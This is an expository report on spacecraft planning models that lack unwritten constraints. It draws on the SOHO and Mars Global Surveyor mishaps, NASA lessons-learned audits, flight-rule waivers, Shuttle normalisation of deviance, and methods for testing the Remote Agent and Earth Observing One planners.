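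The misdirected correction overwrote two unrelated settings, disabling the software limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupting the direction in which the antenna would point during an emergency. Five months later, on 2 November, a command to move the panels to control the spacecraft's temperature drove one of them against its mechanical stop.

Fault protection treated this as a jammed panel and turned the spacecraft to an emergency attitude that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. When the battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it, and the other battery could not carry the load alone. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers could not see any of this. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* estimates that within 11 hours the batteries were too depleted to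 control the spacecraft's orientation.

The wrong addresses were an error. The limit on the panels was written down, and the onboard software included it until the bad upload disabled it. For the next five months, the spacecraft accepted commands that its hardware could not carry out, just as it would have if the designers had forgotten the limit. A planning model can lose a constraint in the same way when someone edits the model for another reason.

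Fault protection put the spacecraft in an attitude that was unsafe for the battery, so the designers of fault protection either didn't know about the danger or didn't allow for it. A thermal engineer may have known that sunlight from that side would overheat the battery, but assumed that the spacecraft would never stay in that attitude. Or the question may never have come up. NASA doesn't say which. An interviewer could have found an unwritten constraint only if the engineer had known about the danger.

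The review board found that the Mars Global Surveyor team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. In the SOHO case, by contrast, the script contained the check that would have saved the spacecraft. The board thought the Mars Global Surveyor team should have reviewed the control settings periodically to check that they still suited the spacecraft.

### Has a planner's valid plan ever done this?

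People wrote the commands in both mishaps, so neither is an example of a planner producing a dangerous plan. A planner might have done better on SOHO, because it would have rejected the script if its model had tracked the restart function and included the condition on Gyro A. But a modeller who relied on the original description of A_CONFIG_N would not have known that the sequence could stop a gyroscope, and the planner would have accepted the script.

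The planners on Deep Space 1, Orbital Express and Perseverance provide no direct case of a plan that satisfied the planner's model, ran on the spacecraft, and harmed or endangered it because the model lacked a constraint. On Deep Space 1, Remote Agent's plan to switch off the camera never ran in flight, and nobody sent a misconfigured command on Orbital Express. The Perseverance anomaly reports that Waldram counted come closest, but they concern failed activities rather than damage, and the overlap errors behind some of them were mistakes in the model's rules, not missing constraints.

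This evidence contains no documented direct case. That is only weak reassurance, because the evidence covers a handful of planners and comes mostly from the people who built or operated them. People also reviewed or restricted what most of these planners did, which would have prevented some cases.

### What happened to the lessons

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, an online database that the agency has used since the mid-1990s to share experience between projects, has entries on both mishaps. The SOHO entry dates from December 1999, fifteen months after the board's final report. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) lists the Mars Global Surveyor entry, which contains ten recommendations, under September 2007.

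The SOHO entry had therefore been available for more than six years when the Mars Global Surveyor team sent its bad correction. Both missions were in an extended phase when a routine-looking change made on the ground silently disabled a safeguard that wasn't needed until months later. NASA's report on Mars Global Surveyor doesn't mention SOHO, so it is unclear whether anyone on the team had read the entry.

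Reading the SOHO board's report might not have been enough. Its most specific lesson was to enable the restart function after stopping Gyro A. A modeller could easily turn that into a constraint, but it would be useless on a spacecraft with different gyroscopes. The board also recommended that operators verify how a spacecraft responds to changes in its configuration. This would have been good advice for the Mars team, since another memory readout after the June correction might have exposed the mistake. But the advice is meant for people, and planning software could not use it to rule out any particular plan.

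Lessons from one mission are generally hard to use in completing another mission's planning model, because those precise enough to model often apply to only one spacecraft and broader ones are usually too vague. Someone who understands the new spacecraft has to work out what the old lesson implies for it.

Designers can also fail to apply a lesson that is both clear and widely applicable. After losing Mars Observer, launched in 1992, NASA concluded that spacecraft should transmit data during critical events. The designers of Mars Polar Lander left out the equipment to do so during landing, and NASA lost that spacecraft in December 1999. GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit by the US Congress's investigative office, uses this as its main example of a lesson NASA had not heeded.

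### How often managers used the database

In June 2001, GAO sent an online questionnaire to all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers to find out how well the agency shared lessons internally. It received 115 usable replies (60 per cent). About 90 per cent of respondents said they were very knowledgeable about lessons from their own programme. Only 15 per cent said this about other programmes at their own NASA centre, and nobody said it about programmes at other centres.

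The database had done little to change this. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) reports that 27 per cent of the managers had not heard of it before the survey and only 17.5 per cent had ever applied a lesson from it. In the previous two years, 23 per cent had submitted a lesson. Fifty-eight per cent said NASA's systems infrequently let them find the right lesson at the right time.

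Some of the reasons were practical. The database held over 900 lessons, and one official said that it took about two weeks to go through them all. Once lessons were entered, nobody checked whether they still applied. Unwritten constraints also often begin with somebody's mistake, and several managers were reluctant to report failures in case others judged them to be poor managers.

Managers mostly learned from engineering reviews, briefings and informal conversations with colleagues, and they chose mentoring as the best way to improve how lessons are shared. These methods may work quite well within a mission, because an operator who remembers an old anomaly can explain it to a newcomer in far more detail than a database entry would contain. But she can pass it on only to people who talk to her while she is still there.

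A decade later, the NASA Office of Inspector General returned to the database in its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), which surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA had launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Twelve had contributed to the database and sixteen had used it, but only six of those users found it useful. Another user had found nothing helpful but was glad "to say that we had checked this box".

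These figures don't show an improvement, even though they look better than GAO's. The auditors asked a smaller group different questions, and using a database is a much weaker test than applying a lesson from it. Their other findings suggest a decline. Until 2007, NASA's policy was for managers to submit lessons throughout a project. After that, it required lessons only at the end, when a project might have had several managers and its staff might have forgotten the early problems.

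The number of lessons submitted varied widely between NASA's centres. From 2005 to 2010, JPL submitted 71. Johnson Space Center, the home of Mission Control, submitted six, and Goddard Space Flight Center, where the SOHO team worked, submitted seven. Kennedy Space Center submitted 85, but 78 of them came in a single year and concerned the Space Shuttle. Funding does not explain the differences. Between 2008 and 2010, JPL received $70,000 for this work and produced 35 lessons, while Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and produced five, although part of Glenn's money paid for agency-wide activities.

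A centre with few entries in this database may still have learned from its anomalies. GAO had found that Goddard kept its own collection of lessons, and one manager told the Inspector General that his project applied its lessons to the next satellite in the series. Passing lessons on this way is probably more reliable than using a database if the same people build and operate the next satellite.

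The finding most relevant to planning models is that six of NASA's ten centres did not cross-reference recorded lessons to their engineering standards. A planner can use a lesson only after somebody has turned it into a constraint, and a modeller is much more likely to work from a standard or a flight rule than to search a database of old mishaps. If nobody updates those documents, a lesson can remain on the public record without ever affecting a plan.

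NASA's Chief Engineer accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer, though he still considered the database a worthwhile investment. The 2012 review appears to be the latest audit devoted to the database. Neither GAO nor the Inspector General surveyed flight controllers or the people who build planning models, so their audits don't show how many lessons reach these groups by other means.

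### When the people who remember leave

Informal knowledge depends on people staying, and SOHO's team had changed a good deal by 1998. The original operators had received substantial training, but their replacements had fewer opportunities to train. The team had videotapes of earlier training sessions but no time to watch them. The contractor had eliminated the post of lead engineer. The NASA official who directed operations spent less than a tenth of his time on SOHO, and his post had changed hands five times, most recently three weeks before the loss.

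The SOHO board linked the team's limited training to its heavy reliance on the two outside specialists. This is fairly good evidence that turnover contributed to the mishap, though it wasn't the only cause. A well-trained team on an overloaded schedule might also have skipped the check on Gyro A.

The evidence from Mars Global Surveyor is weaker. NASA had reduced the mission's budget and staff as it aged, and nobody had assessed the risks of normal turnover. The review board found no direct evidence that the reductions had caused the loss, but judged that such reductions can increase risk. Either a new employee or a veteran could have typed the wrong memory address, but a veteran might have been more likely to question the result.

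NASA has recently lost people much faster. Space Explored's *NASA can build what’s next, but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026) summarises a July 2026 GAO report, which found that the agency lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, or 22 per cent of its workforce. The losses had affected 25 of its 36 largest projects. In many cases, fewer experienced people were available to review technical decisions, and those reviews are where an unwritten constraint is most likely to come up.

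Senior staff made up a large part of the losses. Eos cites a July 2025 Politico report that at least 2,145 high-level employees were set to leave, 607 of them from Goddard. Most had accepted early retirement, a buyout or deferred resignation, so NASA had some notice, but the figures don't show how much of that time managers used to record what the departing employees knew.

Cost and schedule are poor measures of lost operating knowledge, though the projects' results on both look good so far. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that only two of the 18 major projects in development had fallen behind schedule in the past year, by two months in total, and three had gone over budget, by a total of $501.4 million. SOHO, too, returned excellent science for more than a year after its team left out the restart command, until somebody scheduled the calibration and the manoeuvre on the same day.

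## What does a planner lose when rules are waived in practice?

A planning model can include a flight rule exactly as managers approved it and still misrepresent how a mission operates, because teams sometimes waive their rules. A waiver is formal permission to break a rule in a particular case, usually with conditions. Those conditions are recorded in the waiver's paperwork or remembered by the people who agreed to it, so a modeller who reads only the rule will miss them. The evidence about waivers comes from missions commanded by people and from planning tools on the ground.

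### Who grants a waiver, and for how long?

NASA has a written procedure for waiving its mission assurance requirements, which are agency-wide rules on safety and reliability. These requirements are broader than flight rules, but the procedure is an example of a careful waiver process. *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), a directive due to expire on 21 December 2026, requires projects to comply with every requirement until they are formally granted relief. It also calls asking for relief "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements".

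Anyone requesting a waiver must identify the requirement, describe the proposed departure from it and explain why the project cannot or should not comply. They must also state how the risks to people, property and the mission would change, what else the project will do to manage those risks, and when, if ever, it will comply. If the departure endangers people, those people or their official representatives must formally accept the risk.

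NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance usually delegates the decision on whether to waive a rule to the project's assigned safety official, but keeps it for a few subjects such as orbital debris and nuclear safety. Under an older NASA standard, from 2010, the safety official's signature covers only approval of the departure from the rule, and someone senior to the requester must accept the risk.

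At JPL, a standard waiver of one of the laboratory's design rules needs the approval of nine officials, including the project manager and the chief engineer, though a streamlined version needs only four. Waivers of flight rules can require fewer approvals. According to Hayden and Tumer's *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (2005), when a JPL mission faces an event that must succeed, such as entering orbit, the manager of the operations team approves the command sequences and any flight rule waivers they need.

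The 2010 standard also allows a quick waiver during live operations, such as to correct an unexpected problem. Staff must still analyse the change in risk and record it in the operation's log. Two senior officials then sign the waiver for the immediate operation and a set period. If one of them is elsewhere, that person can agree verbally and sign later. The managers who would normally handle a waiver request review it as soon as possible and decide whether it needs the full process.

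Some waivers expire automatically. NASA's *STS-120 Flight Rules* (2007), written for one Space Shuttle mission, override the generic rule books wherever the two conflict, but this waiver applies only to that flight. Other waivers may never expire, because a project can tell NASA that it does not expect to comply at all.

### Why the rover team wanted planners to allow waivers

The team that operated Spirit and Opportunity occasionally waived a flight rule when the final simulation found a violation. According to Barrett and colleagues, a waiver can be justified when the team knows enough about the situation to conclude that the rule does not apply, or when an anomaly has already put the spacecraft at risk and breaking the rule may reduce that risk.

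Planning researchers often model flight rules as hard constraints, which no valid plan may break, and treat every violation as a flaw for the planner to repair. Barrett and colleagues warn that a tool may be much less useful if it cannot accommodate waivers, although they want safeguards on waivers. They do not describe any specific rule the team waived or count the waivers, so their lesson rests on their experience running the mission.

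Hard constraints are especially troublesome in emergencies. Suppose a flight rule forbids running a heater when the battery is below 40 per cent. The battery is below that level, and a fuel valve will freeze within the hour unless the heater runs. The operators might decide that draining the battery further is the smaller danger and run the heater. A planner that must both keep the valve warm and obey the rule would find no plan.

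### How often the Shuttle programme made exceptions

The best figures on exceptions come from the rules that protected Shuttle crews from overwork. Before the first flight, NASA had only a handbook of typical work days, including a 20-hour launch day. Clevenger and colleagues report that these loose guidelines left crews tired, which could have led to mistakes during critical operations. They also report that NASA wrote several memos to tighten the guidelines. By the end of 1986, NASA had replaced the handbook and memos with formal constraints on sleep, meals, exercise, spacewalks and the length of the crew's day.

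These constraints were first an appendix to another document, and NASA approved exemptions from them on more than half of its missions in that period. It later gave them their own document and improved the data behind them. It then granted exemptions on all 21 missions up to and including STS-107, which ended in the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its seven crew members in February 2003. After that, more senior managers examined each request. They weighed the violations against the mission's success and whatever the planners had done to compensate, and accepted violations on only 7 of the remaining 22 missions.

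The figures show that the written constraints poorly described how NASA scheduled its crews. A planner that treated them as hard constraints would have rejected the actual plan for all 21 missions. It might have found another plan by dropping some work, but the programme office often required more work than would fit in the crew's day.

The counts are a weak measure of safety because they record only whether a mission had an exception. One astronaut's short lunch counts the same as several nights of lost sleep for the whole crew. Clevenger and colleagues give no figures for fatigue or errors. The later drop may mean crews had easier schedules, but planners may also have stopped requesting exceptions they expected managers to refuse. The missions changed too, and all but one of the last 22 went to the International Space Station. Columbia broke up because of damage to its wing, so the run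 of 21 exceptions is not evidence that tired crews caused the accident.

An exception on every mission suggests that something was wrong with either the constraints or the workload. Clevenger and colleagues recommend that crews, doctors, flight controllers and planners agree on such constraints at the start and check that missions can meet them.

### One rule and one condition

The Earth Observing One satellite provides a simple example of a conditional exception. Hayden and Tumer describe an onboard monitor that responded if the satellite began to turn towards the Sun with its instrument covers open, because sunlight would damage the instruments. The same turn was safe in the Earth's shadow, so operators disabled the monitor when they needed to make the turn there and enabled it again afterwards.

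The monitor was an automatic safeguard and not a flight rule, but a flight rule could easily have the same exception. Suppose that the satellite takes 100 minutes to orbit the Earth and spends 35 of them in shadow, and that the turn, including the return, takes 10 minutes. The satellite must complete the turn before it leaves the shadow, so it can safely start only in the first 25 minutes of shadow. The modeller could represent the rule in three ways:

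| Rule in the model | Start times the planner allows | Unsafe start times among them |
|---|---|---|
| Never turn towards the Sun with covers open | None | None |
| No rule | All 100 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Turn only if the satellite stays in shadow throughout | 25 minutes | None |

The absolute rule prevents the planner from ever scheduling a turn that the operators know is safe. They would probably add the turn by hand after the planner had finished, much as the rover team added commands to MAPGEN's schedules, or switch the rule off. Either way, the planner would no longer protect the instruments while the satellite was pointing them at the Sun. If the operators had to do this every week, they might also come to see the rule as a nuisance.

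Deleting the rule is worse, but a modeller could have seemingly good evidence for doing so. The flight records would show the satellite turning towards the Sun with its covers open, perhaps dozens of times, without damage. By Aineto and Scala's logic, each success proves that closed covers are not a precondition of the turn. That is correct, because the real constraint also involves the shadow. But if the model does not include the satellite's position relative to the shadow, the modeller can only keep the absolute rule or remove it, and the records count against keeping it.

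Disabling the monitor also creates a new constraint that somebody must enable it again. SOHO's operators left out a similar re-enable command, and nothing went wrong for more than a year.

### Putting a price on breaking a rule

Planning researchers have a standard way to represent limits that a plan may break at a cost. They call them soft constraints or preferences, and Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long added them to the main planning language in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (2005). The planner looks for the plan $\pi$ with the highest score, which could be

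$$\text{value}(\pi) - \sum_i w_i\, n_i(\pi)$$

Here $n_i(\pi)$ is the number of times the plan breaks rule $i$, and $w_i$ is the penalty for breaking it once.

This does not solve the satellite's problem. If the turn is worth 10 points and the penalty is 8, the planner gains 2 points by making it, whether the satellite is in shadow or in full sunlight. If the penalty is 12, the planner never makes the turn, even in shadow. No penalty gives the right answer in both cases, because the score doesn't depend on whether the satellite is in shadow.

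A penalty can also stop working when the goals change. If a scientist raises the value of a turn from 10 points to 20, a penalty of 12 no longer prevents it, even though the turn still exposes the instruments to sunlight.

Soft constraints are more suitable when harm increases gradually. A crew loses far less by working ten minutes into its free time than by working three hours into it, so a penalty for each minute would be reasonable. Soft constraints would also have let MAPGEN's users ask for a measurement as near noon as possible. But a planner with soft constraints breaks a rule whenever doing so improves the plan's score, without anybody approving the change or accepting the risk. If the mission wants a person to make that decision, the planner has to stop and request approval.

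### Letting a person accept the violation

SPIFe, a planning tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, lets the user decide what to do about a rule violation. Missions have used versions of it to plan work for Mars landers and for astronauts on the space station. In *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)*, Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy explain that they did not want an automated planner to force choices on the user. The tool checks the plan after each edit, lists the violations and offers common fixes. The user can apply a fix, or waive the violation and type a reason. SPIFe saves the waiver and the reason with the plan.

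Users accept rule violations in many cases. Aghevli and colleagues report that they sometimes do so as a one-time exception, but more often because the model contains an error or omission. They give no numbers, but if they are right, old waivers would be one of the best places to look for mistakes in a planning model. For example, if operators keep waiving the sunlight rule and giving "in shadow" as the reason, a modeller can see which condition to add.

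Somebody still has to read the file. Aghevli and colleagues point out that teams have no time during a day's planning to update the model to match what operators know about the rover, and they do not describe anyone doing this later. The tool would accept a reason such as "OK per thermal team", but a modeller would learn very little from it.

Frequent false alarms are also a risk. Suppose nine in ten flagged violations come from faults in the model. A user who waives all of them will be right nine times in ten, but will also waive the one that could damage the spacecraft. The tool records each waiver but can't ensure that the user considered the violation first.

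SPIFe can also enforce constraints strictly. In *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support*, Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues describe an optional "constrained move" mode, which prevents users from moving an activity to a time that would violate the modelled constraints. They suggest it for unexpected changes to the plan during operations, which makes sense because people in a hurry make mistakes. But Barrett and colleagues include emergencies as one of two situations in which a team may need to break a rule, so users must be able to turn the mode off.

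Both modes require someone at the screen. A planner on a distant spacecraft would have to wait for the next radio contact before a person could accept a violation, which could be too late in an emergency.

### Writing the waiver into the model

A modeller can instead add the waiver to the model as a conditional rule. If $R$ is the original rule, the planner may accept a plan when

$$R \;\lor\; (C \land A \land t \le T)$$

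where $C$ is the condition that makes the exception acceptable, $A$ is any extra action that the waiver requires, $t$ is the time and $T$ is when the waiver expires. For the satellite, $C$ is that it stays in shadow throughout the turn, and $A$ is that the plan enables the monitor again afterwards. Outside these conditions, the original rule still applies.

Much of what this formula needs is already in a good waiver request. NASA asks for a description of the departure, other actions to manage the risk, and when the project will comply. Because of those other actions, a waiver may add constraints as well as remove one. The added constraints are easy to overlook because people tend to think of a waiver only as removing a constraint. If managers let a Shuttle crew work late on condition that it had a longer rest the next day, a planner would need to know both the permission and the condition.

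The reason for the waiver does not fit into the formula, but the modeller should keep it beside the rule, as ConFRM's designers proposed for flight rules. JPL links its design rules to lessons learned and other background material, partly so that people who change a rule don't unknowingly undo the fix for an earlier problem.

Conditional rules take work to write, and they suit only exceptions whose conditions the planner can check, such as whether a satellite will be in shadow. The planner cannot easily check whether "analysis of the current circumstances" shows that a rule does not apply, and nobody can list in advance every emergency in which breaking a rule would be safer than obeying it. A sensible approach is probably to write conditional rules for recurring exceptions and have the planner flag everything else for a person to decide. Penalties can then represent real preferences, such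 as a crew's free time.

### When exceptions become normal

Recording every waiver will not help if the waivers themselves are unsound. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this can happen by tracing the events that led to the loss of the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the Shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found that gas had eroded a seal on the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and continued flying. When later flights brought more erosion, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

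Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People see a departure from what they expected, find a reason to accept it, and then use it as the standard for judging the next one. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, including those for waivers, although she had expected to find them breaking rules. In 1985 NASA formally made the seals a constraint on launching, and the manager of the booster project then waived that constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had no system to ensure that all levels of management considered such waivers.

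The Challenger launch also came close to being a valid but unsafe plan. The Shuttle's written launch criteria allowed air temperatures down to 31°F (about −1°C), and it was 36°F at launch. The night before, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised against launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The booster project's manager objected that the engineers were trying to create a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A planner that checked only the written temperature limit would have found no violation.

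The board that investigated the loss of Columbia saw the same pattern. The Shuttle's design requirements did not allow its external fuel tank to shed debris, but foam had come off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. As more flights landed safely, managers came to treat foam as a maintenance issue or an accepted risk. On Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing. The board also counted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a Shuttle, more than a third of which NASA had not reviewed in ten years. It recommended an independent technical authority to control the requirements and all waivers to them.

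Past success was weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. Even if all 24 earlier flights had tested the seals equally hard, a run of 24 successes would have a 5 per cent chance of happening with a risk of disaster as high as 11.7 per cent per flight, because

$$(1-0.117)^{24} \approx 0.05$$

Waiving a rule can be the right decision. The Earth Observing One operators were right to turn their satellite in shadow, and a team that refused to break any rule during an emergency could lose its spacecraft. The satellite's operators knew why sunlight was dangerous, so they knew when the turn would stop being safe. With the foam, however, NASA relied heavily on the safe return of earlier Shuttles, which gave it no way to tell which launch would be different.

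A modeller can encode a condition for waiving a limit, but not a general feeling that waivers have been fine so far. If nobody can say what would make a waiver unacceptable, the modeller has no condition to encode. Loosening the limit to match recent practice would then build the drift from the original limit into the model. If a limit is 10 units, managers waive it up to 12, and a modeller changes it to 12 to stop the warnings, a later request for 13 will look like a departure of one unit. It is actually three units beyond the limit that the engineers originally justified.

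## Can testing and review find a constraint that nobody wrote down?

Deep Space 1 carried out Remote Agent's onboard plans without waiting for anyone's approval, so the developers had to find mistakes in the planning model beforehand. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested the planner and where they think the tests fell short. The tests exposed more than a hundred bugs, but the objection to switching off the camera came from people who had looked at a plan.

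### How the team chose its tests

The planner could fail by running out of time before it found a plan, or by returning a plan that broke an accepted requirement. Smith and colleagues described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, whether the camera was on and how long a turn would take. A test engineer chose a few values for each parameter, largely by intuition, which still left about 30 billion possible combinations.

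The team cut this number with all-pairs testing, which selects cases so that any two values of different parameters occur together at least once. Three settings with two values each have eight combinations, for example, but four cases cover every pair:

| Case | Camera | Heater | Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Busy |
| 2 | On | Off | Idle |
| 3 | Off | On | Idle |
| 4 | Off | Off | Busy |

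The saving grows with the number of parameters, and the team needed only 126 all-pairs cases. But the method can miss bugs that appear only when three values coincide. The four cases above, for example, would miss a bug that requires the camera on, the heater on and the recorder idle.

A failed all-pairs case was also hard to diagnose, because it differed from the normal input in several ways at once. The team therefore added an all-values set, in which each case changed a single parameter of an input that already worked. If parameter $i$ has $v_i$ values, $n$ parameters need

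$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-1)$$

cases, which is one for the normal input and one for every other value. The team generated this set separately for three kinds of situation, which gave 119 cases in all.

The whole suite had 289 cases, and each round of testing took nearly six work-weeks. Running the cases took only about half a day of that. The team spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, because the model and the planner's inputs kept changing, and another week and a half reviewing the results.

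### What the oracle could check

A test oracle is a program that checks a plan produced in a test against some standard of correctness. For that standard, Smith and colleagues wrote a small, separate set of requirements in formal logic rather than use the planning model, because they saw "little point in validating the model against itself". Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of the requirements for completeness and accuracy.

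The oracle also compared each plan with the model's own constraints, in order to catch faults in the planning software. Those constraints had the form

$$A \rightarrow B \land R(A,B)$$

which means that if activity $A$ is in the plan, $B$ must be there too, and the two must stand in the time relation $R$. For example, if the plan photographs an asteroid, the spacecraft must point the camera at the asteroid throughout.

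Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can fail because the requirements may be incomplete or their English translations wrong. An oracle built from an incomplete list will accept a plan that breaks an unwritten rule, and more test cases do not help. On the invented spacecraft, a tester could try all 12 start times for imaging after a radio pass. If the requirements omitted the 20-minute wait, the oracle would accept all 12, including the four unsafe ones.

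Something like this probably happened with the camera. The six-day plan was a baseline for the tests, and it included switching the camera off. If the requirements had forbidden that, the baseline would have failed. Reviewers can spot a wrong requirement much more easily than a missing one. The engineers who reviewed the list may not have known about the thermal concern, or may not have thought of it while reading about other things.

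A model checker can replace the sample of test cases with a search through every plan that the model allows, at least for small models. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* explains how to make it search only for plans that a planner might return. The user asks it to prove

$$\neg\,(F\,\neg p \,\land\, F\,g)$$

where $F$ means "at some point", $p$ is a safety property and $g$ is the goal. If the proof fails, the checker returns a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the safety property on the way. This would catch the combination of three settings that the all-pairs cases missed, as long as somebody had stated that the combination was unsafe. The user still has to supply $p$.

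### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues counted how many bugs the two main test sets detected and how many were found in other ways, such as through interface tests or by chance during development.

| Type of bug | Detected by the two test sets | Found only in other ways | Share detected by the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 32 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 | 82% |
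| Interfaces with other software | 28 | 24 | 54% |
| Planning engine | 27 | 30 | 47% |

Together, the test sets caught 88 per cent of the bugs in the first two rows and half of those in the last two. The simpler all-values set detected 104 of the 129 bugs.

These are shares of the bugs that somebody found. A plan that broke an unwritten rule would have counted as correct, so it would appear in neither the detected bugs nor the total. The 88 per cent is fairly good evidence that the tests could find violations of known requirements, but it does not show how many requirements were missing.

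The tests also missed some ordinary bugs. One depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next opportunity to photograph asteroids, and the length of the turn between the two activities. All-pairs testing did not detect it, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software.

Shortly before the flight, the developers ran more targeted tests. They worked out by hand 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change, then ran 88 cases at, near and between those times. The tests uncovered two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5 per cent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of two days, so the team prepared procedures for that case.

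Testing at boundaries is efficient, but the developers could find only the boundaries in their model. The invented spacecraft's model has no boundary at 20 minutes after a pass, so a tester using this method would have no particular reason to compare a start at 19 minutes with one at 21.

### Late changes

The developers had concentrated their tests on the goals they expected to use in flight. In March 1999, the project's new restrictions forced them to compress the six-day scenario into two days, so they deleted five goals and changed others. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new scenario exposed no new bugs, and in another that it left less slack between activities, which caused new failures to find a plan. The second account seems right, because Bernard and colleagues report many new planner problems in the last four months, most of which involved running out of time.

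Some of the tests' assumptions also turned out to be wrong. The test cases included turns of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour.

By then, fixing the model was itself risky, because every change required another round of tests. A board reviewed 66 proposed changes to the Remote Agent software and rejected 18, becoming stricter as the flight approached. In some cases the team left the model alone and adopted a flight rule to keep the spacecraft out of situations the model handled badly. This was sensible for an experiment lasting a few days, but testing had now added constraints that were not in the model, and anyone who reused the model later would have needed them too.

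### What the flight showed

The experiment began on 17 May 1999, and Remote Agent produced its first plan correctly. The next morning, controllers noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine on time. A timing fault in the executive, the part of Remote Agent that carries out plans, had left two processes waiting for each other. The fault had never appeared on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

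The spacecraft did not appear to be in danger, and the team stopped the experiment to investigate. On 21 May the team ran a six-hour scenario that covered the remaining objectives. During that run, a message between the spacecraft's other software and Remote Agent was lost, but this did no harm. The planner showed no fault in either run, so the flight's best-known failure is not an example of a missing planning constraint.

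The planner has a clean record, which is encouraging, but it planned for a few days of flight at most, on scenarios that the developers had adjusted to meet the project's restrictions. A missing constraint that affected none of the goals in those scenarios would have gone undetected.

During the flight, the team also ran an identical copy of the planner on the ground to predict what the onboard planner would do. The onboard planner had to search longer for its first plan than the copy had in a rehearsal the day before. The team traced this to a file of asteroid targets that was not the same in both places. Running two copies of a planner can reveal different inputs, but not a constraint missing from the model they share, because both copies will make the same unsafe choice.

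### Starting from the harm

The team that put a planner on the Earth Observing One satellite used several methods that depended less on a list of rules. Benjamin Cichy and his colleagues at JPL describe them in a paper in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, the proceedings edited by Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005).

Cichy's team first took timing rules from the operators' spreadsheets and limits from formal procedures, such as a maximum on-time of 19 minutes for one instrument and 60 for another. Engineers and operators with three years' experience of the satellite then reviewed the model together. According to the paper, this verified that the model contained no incorrect parameters or assumptions, but a review can show only that the reviewers noticed none.

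Specialists in each part of the satellite, such as its power system, data recorder and instruments, then carried out a hazard analysis. They studied the commands that the new software could send, listed ways in which it might harm the satellite, and proposed safeguards for each hazard. For example, to stop an instrument overheating, the planner scheduled its on and off commands as a pair with a maximum time between them. If the off command never came, a separate layer of software would switch the instrument off, and if that failed, the satellite's fault protection would do it.

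This method suits unwritten constraints because the expert does not have to remember a rule, only to recognise that a command could cause damage. Deep Space 1's thermal engineers might well have raised their concern long before March 1999 if somebody had asked them what could go wrong if software kept switching off the camera.

However, hazard analysis finds only harm that somebody can imagine. On the invented spacecraft, an engineer who had never heard about the camera's reset would have no reason to list an early image as a hazard, since nobody knows why the reset happened. Specialists who each consider one subsystem can also easily miss interactions, such as a heater and a manoeuvre that strain the same joint. Hazard analysis would also miss rules that exist for reasons other than damage, such as a limit that depends on the ground team's shifts.

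### Showing people a whole plan

The camera objection arose when the Deep Space 1 project analysed the six-day plan in March 1999. Bernard and colleagues' history of the experiment suggests why this happened so late. When NASA reduced Remote Agent to a short experiment in 1997, the developers had to keep contact with the flight team to a minimum. They first explained Remote Agent's expected behaviour to the project at a review in September 1998, and had little further contact with the flight team until February 1999. This is a good reason to show plans to operators as soon as a planner can make them, although it doesn't prove that an earlier meeting would have produced the objection sooner.

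The developers also asked engineers for each subsystem to review records from ground runs of the normal scenarios. These records show individual commands, so a reviewer can notice details that a summary of the plan would leave out.

Inspecting a plan can reveal a missing constraint even to the person who wrote the model. In another paper in the collection edited by Fox and colleagues, Tania Bedrax-Weiss and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center describe software that displays plans as timelines and tests them automatically. They tried it on a model of oil tanks connected by pipes. Before seeing any plan, they wrote a test requiring one batch of oil to enter a certain pipe after leaving its tank, since that pipe was the only way out. The test failed. The timeline showed the oil moving from the tank into a pipe that did not touch the tank, because the model had no rule against this.

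The modellers' test described something that any good plan had to include, and when it failed, they found a general rule they had forgotten to write down. Tests like this can find constraints too obvious for a modeller to mention. They work less well for rules that only a few operators know, because an image taken five minutes after a radio pass does not look absurd to anyone else.

Inspection also depends on who is present and how much they have to read. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that the spacecraft's weekly schedule could contain more than 5,000 activities. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 14 hours. It may therefore be more useful to review a few complete plans while building the model than to check every schedule routinely. But those reviewers will not have considered activities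 that appear only in later plans.

### Comparing the planner's choices with people's

Operators may follow a rule for years without mentioning it, but their past commands still show its effects. Cichy's team therefore gave the planner science requests that the ground team had already handled, and compared the planner's command sequences with the ones people had sent to the satellite. If two commands were in a different order, Cichy's team treated this as a sign that the model might lack a constraint on one or both of them.

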